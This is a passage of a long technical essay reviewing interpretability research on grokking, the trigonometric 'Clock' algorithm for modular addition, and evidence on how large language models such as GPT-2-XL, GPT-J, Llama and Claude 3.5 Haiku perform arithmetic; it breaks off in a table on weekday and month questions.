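The main obstacle to a short proof is noise. Gross and colleagues replaced several of the network's matrices with simpler versions, each with only a small error. They couldn't explain why the errors didn't build up, so their proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made its guarantee worthless. The team suspects that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, a network could run an algorithm in the presence of harmless noise and still have no short proof. The lack of a short proof is therefore only weak evidence against an algorithm, although finding one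 is good evidence for it. The tasks in these experiments, which involve modular groups, permutations and choosing a maximum, are also far easier to specify than most of what a language model does.

### Models that contain both

Philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz defend an intermediate view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They describe a hierarchy of mechanisms that can coexist in one model. Near the bottom are memorised passages, statistics about which words follow one another, and heuristics based on shallow correlations. At the top are compact circuits that capture a principle connecting many facts. They think the useful question is which of these mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than where language models in general belong in the hierarchy.

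Even small networks provide evidence that an algorithm and heuristics can coexist. Networks that Power and colleagues trained on partly wrong equations learned up to about 1,000 wrong answers and still generalised well. Coexistence matters for language models because a right answer doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. A user who has seen a model do well on familiar problems may have seen only its heuristics at work. But the claim that a model contains both is compatible with almost any finding. To make it testable, researchers would have to estimate how much each mechanism contributes, for instance by removing a compact circuit and comparing how much performance drops on common and rare problems.

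### When nobody can read the network

In large models, interpretability researchers rarely find anything as clean as the Clock. Furman's explanation draws on the paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" Neuroscientists studying the chip in an old games console with the methods of their own field would measure the voltage of individual transistors and destroy some to see how the game changes. They might find that a single transistor helps to calculate the score, draw a character and play a sound, which would make the chip look disorganised. But the chip is running a well-organised program, whose variables and subroutines don't correspond to individual transistors. Furman thinks that neurons which respond to several unrelated things may give the same false impression of disorder.

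A messy appearance is therefore weak evidence against a program, but it isn't evidence for one, since a collection of narrow rules would look messy too. We know that the chip runs a program because engineers designed it to, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a trained network. If every failure to find a program means only that researchers looked at the wrong level, it is hard to say what result would count against Furman's hypothesis.

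The opposite hypothesis has the same weakness, because any computation can be split into heuristics if enough rules are allowed. Sodium raises this objection in *The Heuristics Hypothesis* and replies that we should test whether people can understand the resulting rules. Sodium's rough guess is that a model uses between a thousand and a million heuristics each time it processes an input, and that other language models could help to sort them. The rules would have to reproduce the computation faithfully, leave nothing out and include nothing unnecessary. These requirements make the hypothesis easier to refute, but a limit of a million rules is still generous. Sodium also suggests summarising groups of heuristics as a "world model" and concedes that this is "cheating a bit", since it no longer sounds as if heuristics are all there is. I think this concession removes most of the disagreement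 between the two hypotheses if the summary is accurate and much shorter than the list.

The available tools are biased towards simple findings, whether of algorithms or of heuristics. A search for neurons that match ranges and digits will find narrow rules and can easily miss a procedure spread over hundreds of neurons. Fourier analysis has the opposite bias, because it finds waves even in rules about digits. Researchers also choose which networks to study, and Nanda has said that modular addition was unusually easy to interpret because the model was small and the task was clean.

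That remark comes from Nanda's review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the first account of the Clock work. Nanda is proud of the work for showing that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but thinks people overrate the algorithm itself. The methods were specific to modular addition and are of little use on real models, though Nanda hoped they might help explain how language models add. Nanda also thinks readers underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret, and that "true reasoning" is plausibly a mix of many circuits. This is a notable concession from the person most associated with the algorithmic side's best example, but it concerns how far the result extends, not whether it is correct.

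Large networks might also be hard to read because they are badly organised. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so researchers can display each neuron's activity as a picture too. One network came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the team trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the image. The internal pictures were very different, and changing the evolved network's weights varied the skull in much more meaningful ways than changing the trained network's weights.

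Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as how to add numbers, and uses them in different contexts. "Entangled" means that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent, as when the neurons for a person's hair colour also affect the leaves in the background. They compare the result to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places with small differences.

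A fractured model could have one compact procedure for adding prices and a separate one for adding years. Researchers who studied only prices would correctly find an algorithm, even though the model as a whole is a patchwork. That large models are fractured in this way is still a hypothesis. The skull networks each produce only a single image, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always causes fracturing. Ordinary training gave the modular addition networks one formula that covers every pair, which suggests that it doesn't.

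### Networks trained to be readable

Another response to unreadable networks is to train more readable ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections. The OpenAI team looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

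One task is to close a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects an opening mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Its steps don't depend on the words in the quotation, which is a good reason to expect it to work on text the model has never seen.

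A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a bracket detector's output over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Because the circuit averages open brackets instead of counting them, two among 40 tokens give the same result, 0.05, as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

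The bracket circuit is a compact procedure, and its description correctly predicts what happens on new inputs. But the procedure is a shortcut, and its steps explain why it fails on long lists. A short description can therefore hold up under intervention without describing a correct method. To count as an algorithm for closing brackets, the circuit would also need steps that explain why it gives the right answer on long lists.

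It is less clear how much these circuits reveal about ordinary models. Gao and colleagues picked three simple-looking circuits to interpret in detail, and each took about a day. Forcing weights to zero pushes a model towards small circuits, so dense models may do the same tasks differently, although the shared bracket error suggests some similarity. Sparse training is also very inefficient, and the team had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

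Most of the nonzero weights in these models also remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set individual MLP weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters. For one weight in a model trained on simple stories, the changes clustered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". The researchers tested the best rule for each weight on new text. A rule passed only if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text, and did so reliably across ten samples.

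| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the most readable model, 85% of the nonzero weights tested had no reliable rule. This is weak evidence that those weights lack a simple explanation, because the test looks only for conditions under which a weight matters. In the Clock network, a weight is often best explained by its place in a formula that applies to every sum, which a search for conditions could easily miss.

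## Whether training favours compact solutions

Gao and colleagues got small circuits by forcing most weights to zero, but ordinary training has no such constraint. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training examples, and stored answers, partial rules and a general procedure can all do that. The main question is why small networks still so often end up with the general procedure. Gradient descent may tend towards general procedures by itself, given enough time. Or it may build whatever improves the current answers, as the argument from local updates suggests, and produce an algorithm for modular addition only because researchers have chosen data, weight penalties and architectures that favour one. Grokking helps to distinguish these explanations because researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the network still switches from memorising to generalising.

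### The gradual change behind the sudden jump

In the main network that Nanda and colleagues trained, held-out accuracy stays low for thousands of steps and then rises sharply. The finished network relies on waves in *a* + *b* at five key frequencies. They used this knowledge to define two measures, which they calculated throughout training to find out what happens before the jump.

Restricted loss is the network's loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies in its scores. It is low when the Clock algorithm can produce the right answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss after deleting only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues calculated it on the training examples, where it is low if the network can still get the answers some other way, such as from memory.

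| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The training loss barely moves during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, but the network changes how it gets the training answers. Excluded loss rises because the answers come to depend more on the five frequencies and less on memorisation. The sum of the squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change. During cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and held-out accuracy finally rises.

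The jump comes late because the network adds the scores from both solutions. On an unseen pair, the memorised part contributes useless scores, and some wrong answer usually comes out ahead. Suppose this answer leads by 10 points and the Clock circuit slowly builds a lead for the right one. When the circuit contributes 5 points, the right answer has a probability of 0.7% in a choice between the two. That probability rises to 27% at 9 points, 73% at 11 and 99.3% at 15. Steady growth in the circuit can therefore produce a sudden jump in accuracy, and the jump is steeper if the memorised part shrinks at the same time.

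The underlying change isn't perfectly smooth, since restricted loss also falls faster once the jump begins. Researchers can calculate both measures only after learning which five frequencies the network ends up using, and neither measure predicts when the jump will come.

### Why the general solution can win

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so it isn't obvious why it should remove the memorised solution and spare the general one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose an answer. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

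*training loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)*

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the first term by making its scores larger, which makes it more certain of the right answers. But larger scores usually need larger weights, which raise the second term. If two circuits both give the right answers on the training examples, the cheaper way to lower the total is to rely on the one that gets higher scores from smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

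They illustrated this with a simulation in which two fixed answer tables stand in for the circuits. One table is right for every pair, while the other is right for the training pairs and confidently wrong for the rest. Training adjusts only their strengths, *g* for the general table and *m* for the memorised one. On a training pair, the right answer's score is *g* + *m*. The memorised table needs twice the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) at the same strength, and under the simulation's assumption about how scores grow with weights, the penalty is proportional to

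*g<sup>5/3</sup> + 4m<sup>5/3</sup>*

For any fixed total score, this is smallest when *g* is eight times *m*. On an unseen pair, where the two tables disagree, the right answer then scores eight times as high as the wrong one. The simulation produced grokking only when the general table was also slower to learn. Held-out loss fell immediately when both tables were learned equally fast, and never fell when the general table was less efficient.

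A memorising circuit has to store something for each extra example, while a general circuit already gets that example right. Memorising should therefore be more efficient with very few examples, and the general circuit should be more efficient above some critical dataset size. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. As the number of examples grew, networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, needed larger weights to reach the same scores. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric solution did not. But results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

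If there is a critical size, a network that has learned the algorithm from the whole table should go back to memorising when training continues on a small enough part of it. The algorithm is still right on all the remaining examples, but memorising so few of them takes smaller weights. Varma and colleagues found that, with few enough examples, accuracy on the pairs left out fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. As they had predicted, the dataset size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. They call the effect ungrokking, and they also found it on other modular and permutation tasks.

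Ungrokking is strong evidence that gradient descent doesn't favour algorithms as such. Gradient descent replaced a perfect algorithm with a small lookup table because the table had come to need a smaller parameter norm.

Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16% of the table, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy. The solution a network reaches also depends on its starting weights, not only on which solution is more compact, so no single critical size applies to every network. Networks that started with the algorithm kept about 70% accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights reached this level with about 2,000.

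### Feature learning, and grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit takes so long to develop. A rival account makes this delay the main point. Several research groups, whose work He and colleagues summarise, describe grokking as a shift from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy phase, the weights move so little that the network is almost a linear model:

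*output ≈ initial output + Σ (change in a weight) × (initial effect of that weight on the output)*

The initial effects depend on random weights, so they act as fixed, arbitrary features. A network with enough of these features can fit the training pairs, but they contain no information about how the numbers are arranged on a circle. In the rich phase, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves, and the network can start to generalise. The size of the initial weights should matter on this account, because a network with large weights can fit its data with relatively small changes. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by controlling this size.

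This account has the advantage of not needing weight decay. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a two-layer network on 49% of the table with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and it still memorised first and generalised much later. Its weights began to grow when it started to generalise, whereas those of Nanda and colleagues' network were shrinking at that stage. But in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a network trained without weight decay on 80% of the table got all of its training examples right and none of the held-out ones. However, a tenth of its training answers were random, and no general solution can fit those.

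Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has some other, weaker effect that also favours efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer when weight decay is low. The growing weights in Gromov's network don't contradict this, because a circuit's efficiency depends on how large its scores are relative to its weights. But nobody has shown that this effect caused the switch in Gromov's network.

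The clearest evidence for feature learning comes from a system that isn't a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used a kernel machine, which answers a question by comparing it with all the training examples and giving more weight to the similar ones. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity, but theirs updates the measure in rounds:

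1. Fit the training examples exactly, with the similarity of two inputs *x* and *x′* given by (*x*<sup>T</sup>*Mx′*)². Each input is a list of zeros and ones that encodes a pair of numbers, and the matrix *M* determines which entries count.
2. Work out which changes to the input affect the outputs most, on average over the training examples.
3. Build a new *M* that emphasises those directions, and start again.

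With a modulus of 61, held-out accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round and the held-out loss didn't change at first, but *M* changed steadily from the beginning. It developed diagonal stripes, meaning the entries linking the two numbers came to depend only on their difference, or only on their sum. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that a kernel machine with such a matrix carries out the same trigonometric calculation as the Clock.

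Gradient descent and weight decay are therefore not necessary for grokking modular arithmetic. Learning the right features appears to be the hard part, since an ordinary kernel machine learned the task easily when Mallinar and colleagues gave it random striped features. Some pressure towards small solutions remains, because the standard method for fitting a kernel machine exactly to the training data picks the solution with the smallest norm.

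### Why the solution consists of waves

Neither efficiency nor feature learning explains why the general solution should be trigonometric. Gromov took a first step by writing down weights that solve the task without any training. Each neuron adds one wave for each number and squares the total:

*(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)*

Here *A* = 2π*ka*/*p* + φ<sub>1</sub> and *B* = 2π*kb*/*p* + φ<sub>2</sub>, where *k* is the neuron's frequency. The neuron multiplies the result by cos(2π*kc*/*p* + φ<sub>3</sub>) and adds it to the score of each answer *c*. One of the resulting terms is

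*½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> − φ<sub>3</sub>)*

If φ<sub>3</sub> = φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>, the phases disappear from this term, and it is largest for the right answer in every neuron. The other terms keep phases that vary randomly from neuron to neuron, so those terms mostly cancel in a wide network. In the networks that Gromov trained, φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> − φ<sub>3</sub> clustered around zero. These networks were more accurate than the hand-written solution at the same width, because training had produced phases that make the other terms cancel better than random phases do. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar periodic weights in a network that adds four numbers.

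Other weights can fit the whole table too, so there must be a reason why training finds these. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that, for one type of network, waves make the best use of a limited amount of weight. A network's margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score, for the pair of numbers where this gap is smallest. Morwani and colleagues worked out which weights give the largest margin for a fixed total size. For a single neuron with input weights *u* and *v* and output weights *w*, the average lead of the right answer over the wrong ones is proportional to

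*Σ<sub>j</sub> û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)*

where *û*(*j*) is the component of *u* at frequency *j*. Each term multiplies three components, but the limit on the neuron's size applies to the sum of their squares. Splitting the neuron equally between two frequencies divides each component by √2 and each product by 2√2. The two products then add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would give, so the best neurons use one frequency each. Their phases also satisfy Gromov's condition.

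An existing theorem shows that as the weight penalty approaches zero, the weights with the lowest total loss are the ones with the largest margin, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds them. The proof also assumes training on the whole table, so it can't explain generalisation to unseen pairs. In the largest-margin network, every frequency has at least one neuron, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses only five frequencies. The proof does fit McCracken and colleagues' finding that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings use nearly all the frequencies.

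Two papers from 2026 follow the training process itself. At the start, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues show that if these weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron at first grow almost independently. If the phases already match and the neuron's three sets of weights have the same strength *x* at some frequency, the equations in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reduce to

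*dx/dt = Cx² − λx*

where *C* is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Because growth depends on the square of *x*, small advantages quickly become large. Without weight decay, if one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold by the time the stronger one shoots off to infinity. (In a real network, the approximation breaks down before then.) He and colleagues proved that phases matter too, so that the likely winner in each neuron starts with a large strength and nearly matching phases. They compare this to a lottery.

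The equation also suggests that weight decay plays a role, since a frequency grows only if *x* starts above λ/*C* and otherwise fades. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports experiments in which most neurons shrank towards zero and one frequency dominated each neuron that grew.

He and colleagues start by breaking the weights down into waves, which assumes that waves are the right thing to look for. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. For each first number *a*, it uses a table that lists the answer for each second number. For modular addition, this table shifts every number by *a* places. Only single-frequency waves keep their shape under every such shift, changing only in phase. Since the early weight changes depend on the data mainly through these tables, each wave grows or shrinks separately. The same method correctly predicted a pattern in networks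 trained on XOR, a logical operation.

All of these proofs concern two-layer networks without attention, and the evidence from trained networks covers somewhat different cases:

| Claim | Proved for | Observed in |
|---|---|---|
| Waves can solve the task (Gromov) | Wide networks whose neurons square their input | Networks trained with several methods, with and without regularisation |
| Waves give the largest margin (Morwani and colleagues) | Squaring neurons, the whole table and an unusual measure of weight size | Networks with ordinary neurons and weight decay, where one frequency makes up about 90% of a typical neuron's input weights |
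| Initial weights decide which frequency wins (He and colleagues) | Mainly squaring neurons with small initial weights, early in training | Individual neurons tracked during training |
| Data statistics select waves (*Probability-Signature Dynamics*) | The largest terms in the early weight changes, with small initial weights | Networks trained on 80% of the table, with some wrong answers |

### How much the architecture matters

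*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, March 2026) compared a transformer with MLPs on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the table for training. After grokking, the transformer had 98.5% of its embedding energy (the sum of the squared wave strengths) in five frequencies, while two MLPs with different types of neuron had 74.7% and 75.6%. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention pushes a network towards a cleaner solution. This is tentative, since they analysed only one run of each network. Also, one of the transformer's five frequencies is zero, which is a constant and so doesn't distinguish one number from another. They also didn't test whether the MLPs use the remaining quarter of the energy.

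They also varied weight decay, with three runs at each setting. These are the results for a four-layer MLP:

| Weight decay (λ) | Runs that generalised | Average delay after fitting the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None within 400,000 steps |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 steps |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 steps |
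| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Could not fit the training data |

At the best setting, doubling the weight decay stopped the MLP from learning at all. Manir and Rupa conclude that grokking needs a narrow range of weight decay, but their transformer, which they trained with a different optimiser, generalised in every run at weight decays from 0.1 to 5. They also report that four-layer MLPs fail to grok, based on five failures at one combination of settings. A wider four-layer MLP with a higher learning rate and less weight decay succeeded in all five runs, so depth alone did not cause the failures.

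The delay before generalisation also depends on the network's design. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed a one-layer transformer so that the vector in the residual stream always has length 1, which means only its direction can store information, and put a fixed limit on the scores. On addition modulo 113, with ten runs per design, ordinary transformers took on average more than 50,000 steps to generalise. The modified ones took about 2,400, with training and held-out accuracy rising together, and did equally well without weight decay. Making attention uniform in an otherwise ordinary transformer also removed the delay.

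Yildirim suggests that ordinary transformers are slow because their extra freedom allows fragmented solutions like the Pizza algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the uniform-attention result, because Zhong and colleagues found that uniform attention leads to the Pizza algorithm. Yildirim found that keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the scores preserved more than 99% accuracy, but both the Pizza and Clock algorithms would pass that test.

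When trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, the modified transformer fitted the training examples in all ten runs but generalised in none, while ordinary transformers generalised in eight out of ten. Restricting a network to directions helps when the solution consists of angles, but seems to hinder it when the solution needs a different structure. Yildirim had to know what the solution looked like before choosing a design that makes it easy to find.

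### The conditions for an algorithm

No single training method is essential, since networks have grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay and a kernel machine has done so without gradient descent. But the task must have a regular structure, the training examples must cover enough of it, and the system must be able to learn features that match it. Most operation tables have no such structure. Even simple formulas vary in difficulty. Gromov found that networks learn *a*² + *b*² much as they learn addition, but need more data and longer training for formulas that mix addition and multiplication. Nobody knows how to predict which formulas a network will generalise.

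The strength of weight decay also matters. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a network with light weight decay learned both the rule and the random training answers. Five times as much weight decay made it drop the random answers and keep the rule, and doubling that amount stopped it from learning either.

Varma and colleagues state that their explanation assumes a network has a slowly learned, efficient general solution and a quickly learned, inefficient memorised one, with nothing in between. This is the most important condition for the dispute about heuristics, because partial rules would lie in between. One of Manir and Rupa's MLPs provides a small example. It got 19.9% of the held-out pairs right long before it grokked, compared with about 1% for guessing. This is probably because the MLP adds the two numbers' embeddings, so it can't distinguish 5 + 4 from 4 + 5. With 20% of the table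 in training, about a fifth of the held-out pairs are reversed versions of pairs it has memorised.

Ordinary arithmetic has many more such halfway solutions. A rule about the range of the result or its last digit covers thousands of problems, so it should need much less weight than storing their answers separately, and weight decay would favour it over memorisation. A model may well also learn such a rule sooner than a complete procedure. Whether an algorithm would later replace the rules depends on how much loss the rules leave and how much weight the algorithm needs, and none of these experiments measured either for a language model.

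## Whether large language models add as the small networks do

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so representing numbers as points on circles has no obvious use for it. But finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so a language model could use the same kind of waves as the small networks, with periods that suit the decimal system.

Researchers have found waves with these periods in many language models. Separate digit rules would produce the same periods, so experiments that change the waves, or the neurons that produce them, provide better evidence.

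### Waves in ordinary addition

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, ran such an experiment on GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it further on questions like "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of held-out questions right. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers. Some layers raise the scores of all numbers close to the right answer, using waves with long periods. Others raise the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a small number, using waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, which is 108, the MLP in layer 33 favours all the even numbers.

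The team removed either the long or the short waves and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods above about 10 | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Periods of about 10 or less | 78% | 98% | 27% |

The model's errors fit the roles of the waves. Without long waves in its MLPs, the model was off by amounts like 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in its attention layers, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly works out remainders. The division can't be that clean, though, because removing the short waves from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when attention still had them, but by about 51 points when it didn't.

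The waves came from the model's original training on general text. When the team trained the same network on addition from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when the team gave it a pre-trained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. In modular addition, by contrast, small networks develop waves from the task alone. One likely reason for the difference is that a good estimate of size already gets a network close to the right answer in ordinary addition, while modular addition mostly lacks such a partial solution.

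Zhou and colleagues have weaker evidence for models without this extra training. The outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2 contain waves with the same periods, but the team didn't remove them. The weights of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 aren't public, so the team could only look at these models' wrong answers. All of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those from PaLM-2, were off by a multiple of 10. This fits a model that computes the last digit exactly and the size of the answer roughly, but a mistake in the tens column of school addition would also produce an error of this kind.

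Language models very often represent numbers with waves. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. For most of these models, a probe built from sines and cosines could almost perfectly identify numbers from their embeddings, even numbers it had never trained on. On shuffled embeddings, its accuracy was zero. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that the same 63 frequencies dominate the number embeddings of eight models from these three families.

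OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore does not require wave-like embeddings, although this model might still build waves in its later layers. Kadlčík and colleagues also ran a small causal test on Llama 3 1B, in which the probe misread four numbers. Adjusting the embeddings of those numbers to fit the pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%.

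### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the most direct claim that language models use the Clock algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on adding two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively. GPT-J and Pythia scored far higher than in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and prompts with no instructions.

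In their account, the vector for a number *a* is approximately

*C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]*

where *C* is a matrix of fixed weights. The brackets contain nine values, one for the number's size and two for its position on each of four circles. With a single circle this would be an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase on which height shows size and angle shows the position in the cycle.

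To find out whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced the vector for the first number with a substitute for a different number. If the model is working on 20 + 45 and receives a good substitute for 31, the score of 76 should rise. These are the largest average rises at any layer:

| What replaced the number's vector | Rise in the new answer's score |
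|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the new number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect. It also works for numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order has no effect. It recovers less on some other tasks, including about two-thirds of the effect when the model multiplies by 1.5 or solves *x* − *a* = 0.

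The circles seem to make up for imprecision in the straight line. In GPT-J, the line accounts for 99.7% of the variation along its direction. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got under 20% of sums below 100 right, while the model got over 80%.

They propose that GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and MLPs from layer 19 onwards convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons are enough to get 80% of the tested sums right. When the researchers replaced the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

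Kantamneni and Tegmark report that they could not isolate the step that makes the method a Clock. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities to get from two helices to one, but their causal evidence covers only the input and output of this step. A few hundred separate rules, such as "a last digit of 3 and a last digit of 4 give 7", could connect the same input to the same output.

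The case is also weakest for Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models. The helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the last position in this model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model likely uses modified or additional methods. They suggest the cause may be its MLPs, whose neurons multiply two signals instead of passing one through a simple function.

### Rough size and exact digits

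In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its neurons with a larger set of more readable units, called features, and traced how the active features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One combines the approximate sizes of the numbers and gives an estimate near 92. The other has a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5, and 95 is the only answer that fits both paths.

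This is the same split between size and remainder that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. It resembles a collection of heuristics, since neither path alone determines the answer and the last-digit path works like a memorised table. But the table needs only 100 entries to cover the last digits of every possible sum. If the size estimate is always accurate to within five, the two paths together are a complete method for adding two-digit numbers, and why it works can be explained briefly. The tracing was done on a replacement for the original network, so it is less direct evidence than removing waves from the model itself.

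When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence for either side of this debate.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models have separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. They selected neurons whose activations best distinguish problems by the digits in one position. Then they copied the activations of one group from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the units group from the second sum to the first should turn 578 into 573. They tried this on 200 pairs of problems, none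 of which required carrying. The predicted change occurred this often in addition:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Llama3-70B | 24% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 52% |

These results are causal, and the probability mostly moved to answers with only the intended digit changed. This is surprising in models that read 347 as a single token, because nothing in the input separates the digits. But in Llama3-8B, an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the groups, and the swaps still failed about half the time. In the 70B model, the swaps usually failed.

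A model can have separate groups of neurons for each digit and still represent numbers as waves. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value for 8, 78 and 578, so neurons that depend on it contain information only about the units digit. The tens digit needs longer periods, such as 100. When an addition involves no carrying, the columns don't affect one another, so the experiment would find separate groups whether the model adds digits or angles.

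### Circles of weekdays and months

Language models also handle some problems that really are modular. Two days after Saturday is Monday, which is addition modulo 7. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday:

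| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
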